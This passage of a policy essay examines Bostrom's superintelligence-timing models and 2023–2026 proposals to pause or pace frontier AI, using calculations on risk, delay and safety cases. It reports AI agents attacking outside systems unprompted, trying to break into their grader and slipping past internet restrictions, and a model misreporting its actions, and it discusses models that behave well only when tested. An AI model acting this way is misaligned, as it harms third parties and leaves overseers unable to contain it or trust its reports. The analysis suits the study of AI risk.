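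He originally planned to cover that perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* too, but explained in a note above the online version that he had left it for later work, which "might never get done". He also wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When readers challenged him online, he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his overall judgement. He thought it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each plausible ethical theory gets a share of the votes.

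### Now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence today or never do. Let L0 be the average number of years they have left without it, L1 the number they would have after a successful launch, and p the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × L1 > L0,

so the highest acceptable risk is p = 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom set L0 at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). For L1, he assumed that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who faced that rate forever would live for an average of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

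Small errors in these inputs barely change the limit. The death rates he cites for people in their early twenties range from 0.05% to 0.08%, which puts L1 between 1,250 and 2,000 years and the limit between 96.8% and 98%. The assumption that the machine would defeat ageing has a much larger effect. If the machine added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The medical breakthrough might also not happen. Suppose that a safe superintelligence has only a 10% chance of ending ageing and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40 years. The average after a launch is then 176 years, and the limit is still 77%. Doubts about the breakthrough would have to be very strong to change the conclusion.

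One reader thought Bostrom was calling a 97% risk acceptable. Bostrom denied this, replying that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. It leaves out how the gains are distributed, and it gives the thousandth year of a person's life the same weight as their next year. It also includes no third option, such as launching later with better safeguards, which most people would choose if they could.

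### How long to wait

Bostrom next let people wait while researchers make the machine safer. Before the launch, each person has a constant yearly chance of dying, m0 = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch it falls to m1 = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)],

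or zero if this comes out negative.

If the risk is 50% today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then r is 0.105 and the best delay is 9.4 years. The table shows why, using the same assumptions.

| Launch after | Chance of living until the launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 62% |
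| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 64% |
| 20 years | 61% | 6% | 57% |
| 40 years | 37% | 1% | 37% |

At first, each year of waiting removes about five percentage points of risk, which outweighs the deaths from ordinary causes during that year. Later, the remaining risk is so small that a year's work removes very little of it, while people go on dying at the same rate. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches about 19%, wherever it started. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is only eight months.

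Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. At an initial risk of 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a delay of 1.7 years if safety work removes 90% of the risk each year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If safety work removes only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. With no safety progress at all, an immediate launch is best in the model even at a 95% risk, because the choice is again between launching now and never launching.

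Repeating the calculation every year wouldn't postpone the launch forever, as one reader suspected it might, because the safety work done in the meantime lowers the risk. In the 50% case, people who repeat the calculation a year later start from a risk of 45% and get a delay of 8.4 years.

The constant death rate is a more serious problem. It gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future, because most people are young and will die decades from now. In the model, 22% of existing people die within ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real figure is about 8%, so the model overstates deaths during a short delay nearly threefold. If 1% of existing people died each year, a reasonable average for the next two decades, the formula would give a delay of about 17 years instead of 9.4, and people would launch at a risk of about 8% instead of 19%. Bostrom used the 2.5%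 rate in the later models too, except in some variations where it changes once the machine exists, so most of his delays are probably too short even for someone who shares his ethical starting point.

### Discounting, quality and the value of extra years

Most people care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Bostrom represented this with a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life fifty years from now worth less than a quarter as much as a year of life today. After discounting, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years and the 40-year life about 18, so the longer life is less than twice as valuable as the shorter one, down from 35 times.

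He then supposed that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, since a machine that cures ageing would probably improve much else. This favours launching earlier, but the effect is limited because a better life afterwards also makes a failed launch a greater loss. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, launching immediately is never best when the risk is above about 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good.

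The last of these changes accounts for the diminishing value of extra years. Few people would accept a fair coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom used a standard economic formula in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from studies of health decisions. Doubling a life's length then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet.

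The table adds these changes one at a time. The delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the limits in the second column follow from its formulas.

| Model | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Delay at 20% risk, 10% progress a year | Delay at 50% risk, 10% progress a year | Delay at 80% risk, 1% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
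| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| And life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| And diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

An ordinary discount rate more than halves the 97% figure. The delays in the middle of the table vary less. At a 50% risk with 10% progress, they stay between about seven and eleven years.

In the last row, people would launch at a risk of 18% in the first case, 21% in the second and 58% in the third. Bostrom may also have allowed too little for caution. Someone with the preferences he assumed would refuse a 50% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, but would accept a 40% chance. Many people would surely refuse that too, and stronger caution would reduce the acceptable risk further.

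### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date depends on the person. Unlike a healthy 20-year-old, an 85-year-old with heart failure can't wait nine years for a safer machine. Bostrom argued that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, a position known as prioritarianism. He concluded that the best launch date is earlier under such theories.

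This depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom preferred to compare people's total lifespans rather than the years they have lived so far. He gave the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thought it implausible that the 10-year-old has a better claim merely for having lived fewer years so far. By total lifespan, the two are equally badly off.

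He also considered the view that a life is full at about seventy, so that later years add little. He acknowledged that this would make the best delay significantly longer, because the young would have much to lose and the old little to gain. He rejected it, arguing that people undervalue late years because those years now bring illness and loneliness. He cited a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998), in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

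That is good evidence that old people want to live, but not that they would gamble with their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom accepted that an old person might prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but thought that young people who love their grandparents would want an earlier one, so the two preferences would roughly cancel. They may not, because a grandchild killed by an early launch would lose sixty or seventy years of life, while a grandparent who died before a later launch would lose a chance at a cure.

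### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thought it more likely to improve in a burst once researchers have built the actual system. Until then, they can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the system in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Progress slows again once the easy problems are solved.

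He therefore split the wait into two phases. The first lasts until someone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least broadly human-level abilities. He did not distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence. The second phase is a deliberate pause between having the machine and deploying it fully. In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk annually until then. Once AGI exists, the yearly rate rises to 70% for about four months, then falls to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

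If the risk today is 50%, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, the same length as the two fast periods combined. The best pause is about nine months if the risk is 20% and 2.2 years if it is 80%, and at 1% there is no pause. Most of the other scenarios show the same pattern, with pauses of a few months to a few years. Bostrom summed up this pattern as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The "swift" half is more controversial. Bostrom also calculated what people should do if they could bring AGI forward. In the same scenario, with a 50% risk, they should build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise exist. Skipping five years of ordinary safety research raises the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%, but they accept the higher risk because fewer people die while waiting.

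This result is sensitive to the death rate. At 2.5% a year, an existing person has a 71.5% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch if it is early, compared with 68.2% if it is later. At 0.8%, which is close to the actual rate, the chances are 73.1% and 75.9%, so the later launch is better. The full model also includes discounting and quality of life, which both favour speed here, so these survival figures don't settle which launch is better overall. But the case for hurrying towards AGI looks much weaker than the case for pausing once it exists.

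The two-phase model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch. Bostrom noted that systems may instead be released gradually, with no single moment of launch, and thought his reasoning would still apply. It applies less well if the machine is dangerous while researchers study it. A system that could escape from the laboratory would make the pause itself risky, and Bostrom's tables don't weigh that risk against the "safety windfall" he expects.

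### Tests before launch

In a further model, the risk when AGI arrives is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time they reduce the risk by a fifth. A machine with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time, so repeated failures suggest that the risk is high, while repeated passes are mildly reassuring. Bostrom calculated that the best policy is to launch after enough good results and otherwise keep working.

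In the scenario with AGI five years away, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports that testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, tests shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk, because good results justify launching sooner. This is close to More's request that people revisit decisions as evidence comes in.

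Testing works only if dangerous machines fail more often than safe ones. Yudkowsky worries that a sufficiently clever opaque system would pass even if it were dangerous. Bostrom modeled tests too weak to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but he did not model a machine that behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Each pass by such a machine would be misleading evidence of its safety.

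### How a pause can go wrong

In the models, people can choose the launch date. Bostrom warned that in practice nobody controls it, and listed more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to stop later. Work may move to less careful companies or countries, or into exempt military projects. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, creating the overhang that More had warned about. A government may build a system of control that outlasts its purpose, and a temporary ban may become permanent.

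He thought the danger depends on who does the pausing. He preferred a pause by a leading company, which would use up its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A moratorium imposed by one government could last too long or push research into the military. An international ban with strict inspections would avoid some of these problems, but he thought it was the most likely to become permanent and feared that enforcing it might lead to something like world tyranny. He was more hopeful about a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period.

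Bostrom estimated that the leading company is ahead by a few months, while the best pause in many of his scenarios is 1.3 years. A company that waited that long alone would lose its lead, so even the pause Bostrom prefers, "slow to berth," would often require rivals to agree to wait or a government to make them.

Bostrom listed ways a pause could go wrong but gave no probabilities for them, so readers can't weigh them against a 20% chance of extinction. One reader dismissed most of them as straw men and argued that a pause in 2023 might have been too early but that one in 2026 would not be. The dismissal goes too far, since evasion and military exemptions are real problems for any treaty. Bostrom mentioned possible benefits of a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research, but only briefly.

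### The missing generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He wrote that if anyone complained about reckless advice, Bostrom could answer that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström thought a philosopher should take responsibility for what he publishes now and what he leaves for a future that may never come. He feared that politicians or the heads of AI companies would read the paper as permission to hurry.

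In the online discussion, Bostrom answered other critics much as Häggström had predicted. He pointed out that the restriction is in the subtitle and that philosophers regularly explore the consequences of views they don't fully share. His earlier papers had done this for the opposite view, which gives enormous weight to future people. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on current services than on preventing climate change.

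The first part of this defence is good, because an argument about existing people is worth having even if it is incomplete. But the critics were right that Bostrom sometimes left out that restriction. He called surgery the appropriate comparison for superintelligence, for example, without adding that this holds only for people already alive. His remark about governments also proves less than he needed because, as one critic replied, caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

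Even a little concern for future generations changes the results. One reader reran the first timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. The delay in the 50% case grows from 9.4 to nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had earlier examined the same trade-off for humanity as a whole and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. In that model, selfish actors should accept more risk. Much of the gap between a few percent and Bostrom's higher figures therefore comes from the choice of whose lives to count.

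Another reader made the point by imagining an offer to kill 97% of humanity today and give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. In the now-or-never model, this is as good as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies, and Bostrom had noted that p can stand for the share of people who die. Almost everybody would find the offer monstrous, but it is better than the gamble for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

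Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery may be wrong even if allowing technological progress is not, and even if the numbers match. He also noted that the lottery produces extreme inequality, whereas everyone shares the same fate in the gamble. The reader had asked why the gamble is any better. Both distinctions are reasonable, but they only explain why the lottery is worse than it looks. Developers who knowingly impose a 20% risk of death on everyone are also doing more than allowing progress.

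### What existing people want

Some critics accepted the restriction to existing people but objected that Bostrom measured their interests only by the length and quality of their lives. Many people also want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that the paper deals with children and parents, and that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the separate analysis of future generations. This reply is hard to accept, because people alive now hold that wish.

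Häggström suspected that ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A supporter of the calculation could answer that people are confused about what is good for them, but Häggström found that alarmingly paternalistic. He complained that the paper doesn't mention consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposed requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

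A majority vote would fit More's wish to consult everyone a decision affects. It would also bind people who lose the vote, including patients who would die during a delay others chose. That is a reason to listen to them, and perhaps to give them some priority, as Bostrom did, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the companies that own the machines.

### Who gets the medicine, and from where

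Readers also doubted that everyone would receive the 1,400 years. If the treatments reach only the richest tenth of the population, average life expectancy after a launch is 176 years, as in the earlier example, and the highest acceptable risk is again 77%. But this average doesn't show that the richest tenth could accept a 97% risk, while everyone else should accept none because they gain nothing from the launch. Unequal access also weakens Bostrom's argument about the worse off, since the poor have a strong interest in an early launch only if they can expect to share in the results.

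One reader worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using an obedient machine to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The models give every failure a value of zero, but such servitude would have a negative value, which lowers the acceptable risk. But Bostrom mentioned that a misaligned machine might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than his figures suggest. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

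Superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Readers asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that ordinary biotechnology, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, will slow ageing within the next few decades. Others mentioned cryonics, which would let some people wait out a long delay by being frozen. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would make a longer delay worthwhile. He thought research on ageing had been slow, though AI might speed it up before anyone builds superintelligence. He also thought there was a fair chance that current cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up.

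*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does consider what happens if the death rate falls first. In the scenario where AGI already exists and the risk is 50%, the pause is 1.3 years at today's death rate. If medicine had already reduced deaths to the level of healthy 20-year-olds, the pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. But this is a side calculation. The main tables assume that only superintelligence will lower the death rate, and the readers were right that this makes waiting look more harmful than it may be.

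### Counting lost opportunities

The third component of More's principle requires estimating forgone benefits, and Bostrom did this more thoroughly than More ever has. He measured the harm from delay and the harm from a failed launch in the same unit, years of life, so readers can calculate how much a year of waiting must improve safety to justify the delay. A supporter of a long pause who accepts his inputs must also accept that waiting causes harm.

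However, the calculation supports More less than he might have hoped. With a 50% risk and steady progress on safety, it favours a delay of several years, and a government that followed it would have to hold developers back. The calculation already counts the full harm of delay, so More couldn't object that it ignores patients.

Bostrom's calculation also has no term for More's burden of proof, which favours developers when the evidence is inconclusive. The model with safety tests represents complete ignorance by treating all seven levels of risk as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. More would probably call this a presumption of guilt. But the formula needs some number, and a presumption of innocence would mean entering a very low one without evidence.

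The third component also covers alternatives, which Bostrom did not fully compare. The special-purpose AI that More recommended in 2023 could greatly reduce the losses from waiting, and a full comparison would include it as a separate column in every table.

The risk estimate must also come from outside the formula. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the first timing model gives an immediate launch at a 1% risk and a delay of 15.9 years at 99%, the figure nearer to Yudkowsky's view. He would probably dispute the 10% as well, since he doubts that researchers are making real progress on machines they don't understand. With a 99% risk and no safety progress, the best option in Bostrom's table is never to launch.

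## Proposals to restrain frontier AI, tested against the principle

Bostrom's models assume that somebody can choose the launch date. In practice, anyone who wants to limit frontier AI also has to decide what to restrict, who must prove what, and when the limit ends. Campaigners, forecasters and the head of an AI company published four such proposals between March 2023 and September 2026, and the proposals differ on all three points.

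### Four proposals

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute letter that More and Bailey opposed, called for governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard criminal courts require for a conviction. A footnote cites the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but those require only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk", which is much easier to show.

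Another footnote lists technologies that society has already paused, including human cloning and changes to the human germline. These examples would hardly reassure More's supporters, since the proactionary principle came out of a campaign against restrictions on that kind of research. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban all AI research or systems already on the market.

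In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement, a single sentence that more than 130,000 people have signed. The statement, quoted in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in force until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's own polling found 64% agreement with this position and 5% support for the status quo.

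The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) names Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, among its six authors. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project called the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The American and Chinese governments reach a deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles behind the deal:

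- The two countries prohibit the rapid "intelligence explosions" that could occur if AI took over AI research.
- Data centres that train frontier models publish what they are doing, including their methods. Those that serve customers stay private.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead.
- If the deal breaks down, the computing power built since it began gets destroyed, for example by kill switches that the rival country controls.

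Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In January 2026 he still thought it was impossible to slow AI down because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). In September he explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being instructed to.

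Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

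| | Pause letter (2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) | Plan A (2026) | "We Must Pace the Frontier" (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Rapid self-improvement of AI | The rate at which companies improve frontier models |
| Who must prove what | Developers, that systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Supporters of superintelligence, that scientists broadly consider it safe and the public wants it | The four principles set no standard of proof, but developers must publish their research | Companies, to evaluators, that they have taken adequate time over safeguards |
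| What ends it | At least six months must pass, with no end date for a government moratorium | Scientific consensus and public support | Superintelligence around 2040, or the collapse of the deal | No fixed date |
| Lost benefits | People keep using existing systems, but no estimate of the loss | AI tools may bring "health and prosperity", but no estimate of the loss | The aim is to enjoy growth once the risks are under control | Described at length, including cures for most major diseases |

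All four proposals are versions of the AI exception, and in three of them the exception covers only part of AI. The AI Futures Project and the two groups of signatories want people to keep using today's tools. Amodei wants to slow down his own products. The pause letter's citation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* links it to a founder of organised transhumanism but doesn't make its signatories transhumanists.

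### One training run, six components

Suppose a developer is about to train a general model that will be much more capable than its last one. Agents built on the last model have escaped from test environments without hurting anybody. Evaluators propose a six-month delay for safety work. The table applies six of More's components to their proposal.

| Component | Application to the training run | Direction |
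|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The evaluators must justify the delay, and training starts if the evidence is inconclusive | Opposes restraint |
| Alternatives | The decision makers compare several safer or narrower options and count what patients would lose | Opposes a ban if an accident is survivable, and otherwise depends on disputed probabilities |
| Priorities | Proven and immediate threats come first, but so do irreversible ones | Favours restraint against escapes, and depends on disputed probabilities for extinction |
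| Proportionality | The harm must be severe and significantly probable, and the restriction narrow | Depends on disputed probabilities |
| Symmetry | A death from disease counts as much as a death caused by AI | Neutral |
| Review | The decision makers reconsider as test results come in | Favours short delays and opposes permanent ones |

More's burden of proof is harder to meet than it looks, because almost all the evidence about a frontier model is on the developer's computers. Outsiders who want to restrict the model may be unable to make their case even if they are right. A prosecutor also has to prove guilt, but can get a search warrant. Amodei's embedded evaluators would play a similar role, giving those who want restrictions a fair chance to meet the burden without moving it to the developer.

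This comparison of the alternatives uses invented numbers. The new model's medical research would prevent 20,000 deaths a year for ten years. An accident would kill 10 million people. The probability of an accident is 1% with ordinary precautions, 0.3% if the developer seals the model off from the internet, and 0.1% if it also spends the six months on safety work. A specialised medical model would provide 70% of the benefits and couldn't cause such an accident. A sceptic thinks the accident probabilities are all ten times too high, and a pessimist thinks they are ten times too low.

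| Option | Expected deaths, sceptic | Expected deaths, middle estimate | Expected deaths, pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Train now, sealed off | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Wait six months, then train sealed off | 11,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| Train only the medical model | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Train nothing | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The sceptic should train now in a sealed environment, the person with the middle estimate should wait six months, and the pessimist should settle for the medical model. All three have followed More's procedure correctly. Each of them should train something, so the component gives a good reason to reject a complete ban when people could survive the worst accident.

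If an accident would instead kill all eight billion people, training nothing is no longer the worst option, even by the sceptic's estimates. The sceptic puts the risk of waiting and then training at 0.01%, which is 800,000 expected deaths, four times as many as training nothing would cause. But if the model would also prevent a tenth of the world's deaths, training nothing would lead to about 62 million deaths over ten years and would again be the sceptic's worst option. Estimates of the benefits therefore matter as much as estimates of the risk, and they are probably just as uncertain.

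Under the proportionality component, the comparison may never take place, because the harm must first be significantly probable. The sceptic would probably say that 0.1% isn't. Some developers set themselves a lower threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company tracks a dangerous capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A risk can be plausible without being probable, so OpenAI prepares for some dangers that More's component would exclude. Preparing for a danger is less burdensome than stopping work, however, so a lower threshold for it is reasonable.

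Proportionality also requires that a restriction be effective, and limits on the pace of AI are hard to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares them with arms control. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count. But from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies and the published research in Plan A would both make checking easier, though a government could still hide a project from them.

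The principle's symmetry requirement applies to both regulators and developers. A regulator violates it by considering the accidents a technology might cause but not the patients it might help, and so does a developer who would demand urgent action against a natural pandemic with a 0.3% chance of killing 10 million people but dismisses the same risk from software.

A model can change a great deal within a few weeks of training, so an annual review would come too late. Testing the model at several points during the run, with a rule that training stops if it fails a test, would suit the review component much better.

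### What the incidents of 2026 proved

Recent events matter most for the priority rules. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

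In September, another OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models. Separately, it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi, quoting the *Wall Street Journal* in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, says this model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and continued tasks without asking the user for permission.

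AI agents have now reached outside systems without authorisation more than once. Opponents of restraint can therefore no longer reasonably call this kind of loss of control hypothetical and rank it below proven threats, as they could before July. Under More's rule, measures against such escapes, such as sealed training environments and constant monitoring, now take priority over measures against dangers that nobody has observed.

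The incidents don't establish a risk of extinction. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that capabilities improve quickly while behaviour doesn't, and extinction would require several further steps that no incident has tested. The priority rule also ranks threats by how certain they are, not by how much harm they do. Under it, an escape that hurts nobody counts as a proven threat, as does malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

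The incidents can still change a reasonable person's estimate of the larger danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that current training methods produce systems that will escape human control whenever they can. Suppose they also think an incident like July's was 80% likely by now if the methods do produce such systems, and 20% likely, through careless testing, if the methods are basically sound. The incident should then raise their estimate from 10% to about 31%. But if they think careless testing alone made such an incident 80% likely, their estimate should stay at 10%.

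Under More's principle, it therefore matters why the agents escaped. Liability can deal with much of the harm if the cause was ordinary negligence, whereas an uncontrollable technology would justify stronger restraint. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought this distinction irrelevant because, as he rightly said, the year's attacks had made safety a real political issue either way.

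The events also partly support More's idea of learning by acting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the July incident taught the company not to rely on a sealed environment alone. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out, so that engineers can find the gaps. It learned this without anyone dying. But the September incident happened two months after the July one, when the company already had a strong reason to look for gaps.

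Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the problems that matter now. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This largely agrees with More and Bailey's argument against the pause letter, that people learn about AI by building it. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion for 2026, because researchers now have plenty to study and need time to do it.

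The developers' own pauses fit easily with More's principle, since he always accepted caution by the people who build a technology. Some may have been ordinary business decisions. Altman described the cancelled release as part of the normal course of events, because the model would not have been good for users. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its new frontier models by six weeks but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

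Voluntary pauses are a weak restraint because a company may pause once but is less likely to do so again if its rivals gain customers each time. OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have long relied on similar arguments. Requiring a developer to present a safety case before training continues reverses More's burden of proof, because training stops if the evidence is inconclusive.

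OpenAI moved towards such a requirement in two stages in September 2026. It first addressed recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as writing that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely". Blackwelder, the head of an environmental group, had used the same phrase, "unless and until", when he asked the Senate in 2002 to put the burden of proof on cloning. Both proposed nearly the same rule for a technology they feared, although OpenAI also wanted democratic choices about the benefits and risks.

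On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should show that they have trained the model to behave as intended, contained it, and monitored what it does. For example, they should keep records that an agent can't alter and have an alarm that can pause a training run automatically. Zvi understood this as a plan for making safety cases and thought that it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, though perhaps still not enough.

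OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as aviation's would be hard, because each new level of capability brings surprises. The guidelines covered neither the company's internal use of its models nor their release. By November it had added a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases.

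OpenAI already bore some of the burden before any of these incidents. Its 2025 framework required sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability, which could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm. The September 2026 guidelines covered frontier training more generally, so the developer would have to show its safeguards even if a model had not reached the "Critical" category.

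The amount of proof matters as much as who has to provide it. To be about 95% confident that fewer than one training run in 10,000 leads to an escape, a developer would need 30,000 independent test runs without one. If the true rate were one in 10,000, that many runs would all be free of escapes only about 5% of the time (0.9999^30,000). Meeting Price's aviation standard of one in ten million would take about 30 million such runs. Even these would prove little if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI recommended checking whether models do this and blocking a run if they do it too often.

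Under its November procedures, OpenAI also judges its own evidence. Its Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee it. More could welcome this as a company taking responsibility for its product, but a critic would see a conflict of interest. The arrangement is probably better than no review, since employees who have to write down why a model is safe may notice gaps in the argument.

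The conflict with More's principle would be larger if every developer had to do the same. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce this and what role governments would play.

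One proposal would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations to decide when a developer has reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures, and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning in steps. Two companies that can't agree on which model is more capable will also disagree about which of them bears the burden of proof.

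Lawyers distinguish between the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade. A developer could be required to produce a safety case, while its critics would still have to persuade a judge that the case was inadequate. Developers would then have to produce the evidence they hold, but inconclusive evidence would still favour innovation, as More wanted. Altman and Brockman's wording goes further, because a developer who has to demonstrate sufficient safeguards also has to persuade.

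### Lost benefits

More's supporters can object that all these proposals would delay treatments for people already ill. The proposers have taken this objection more seriously than the campaigners at Wingspread did. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

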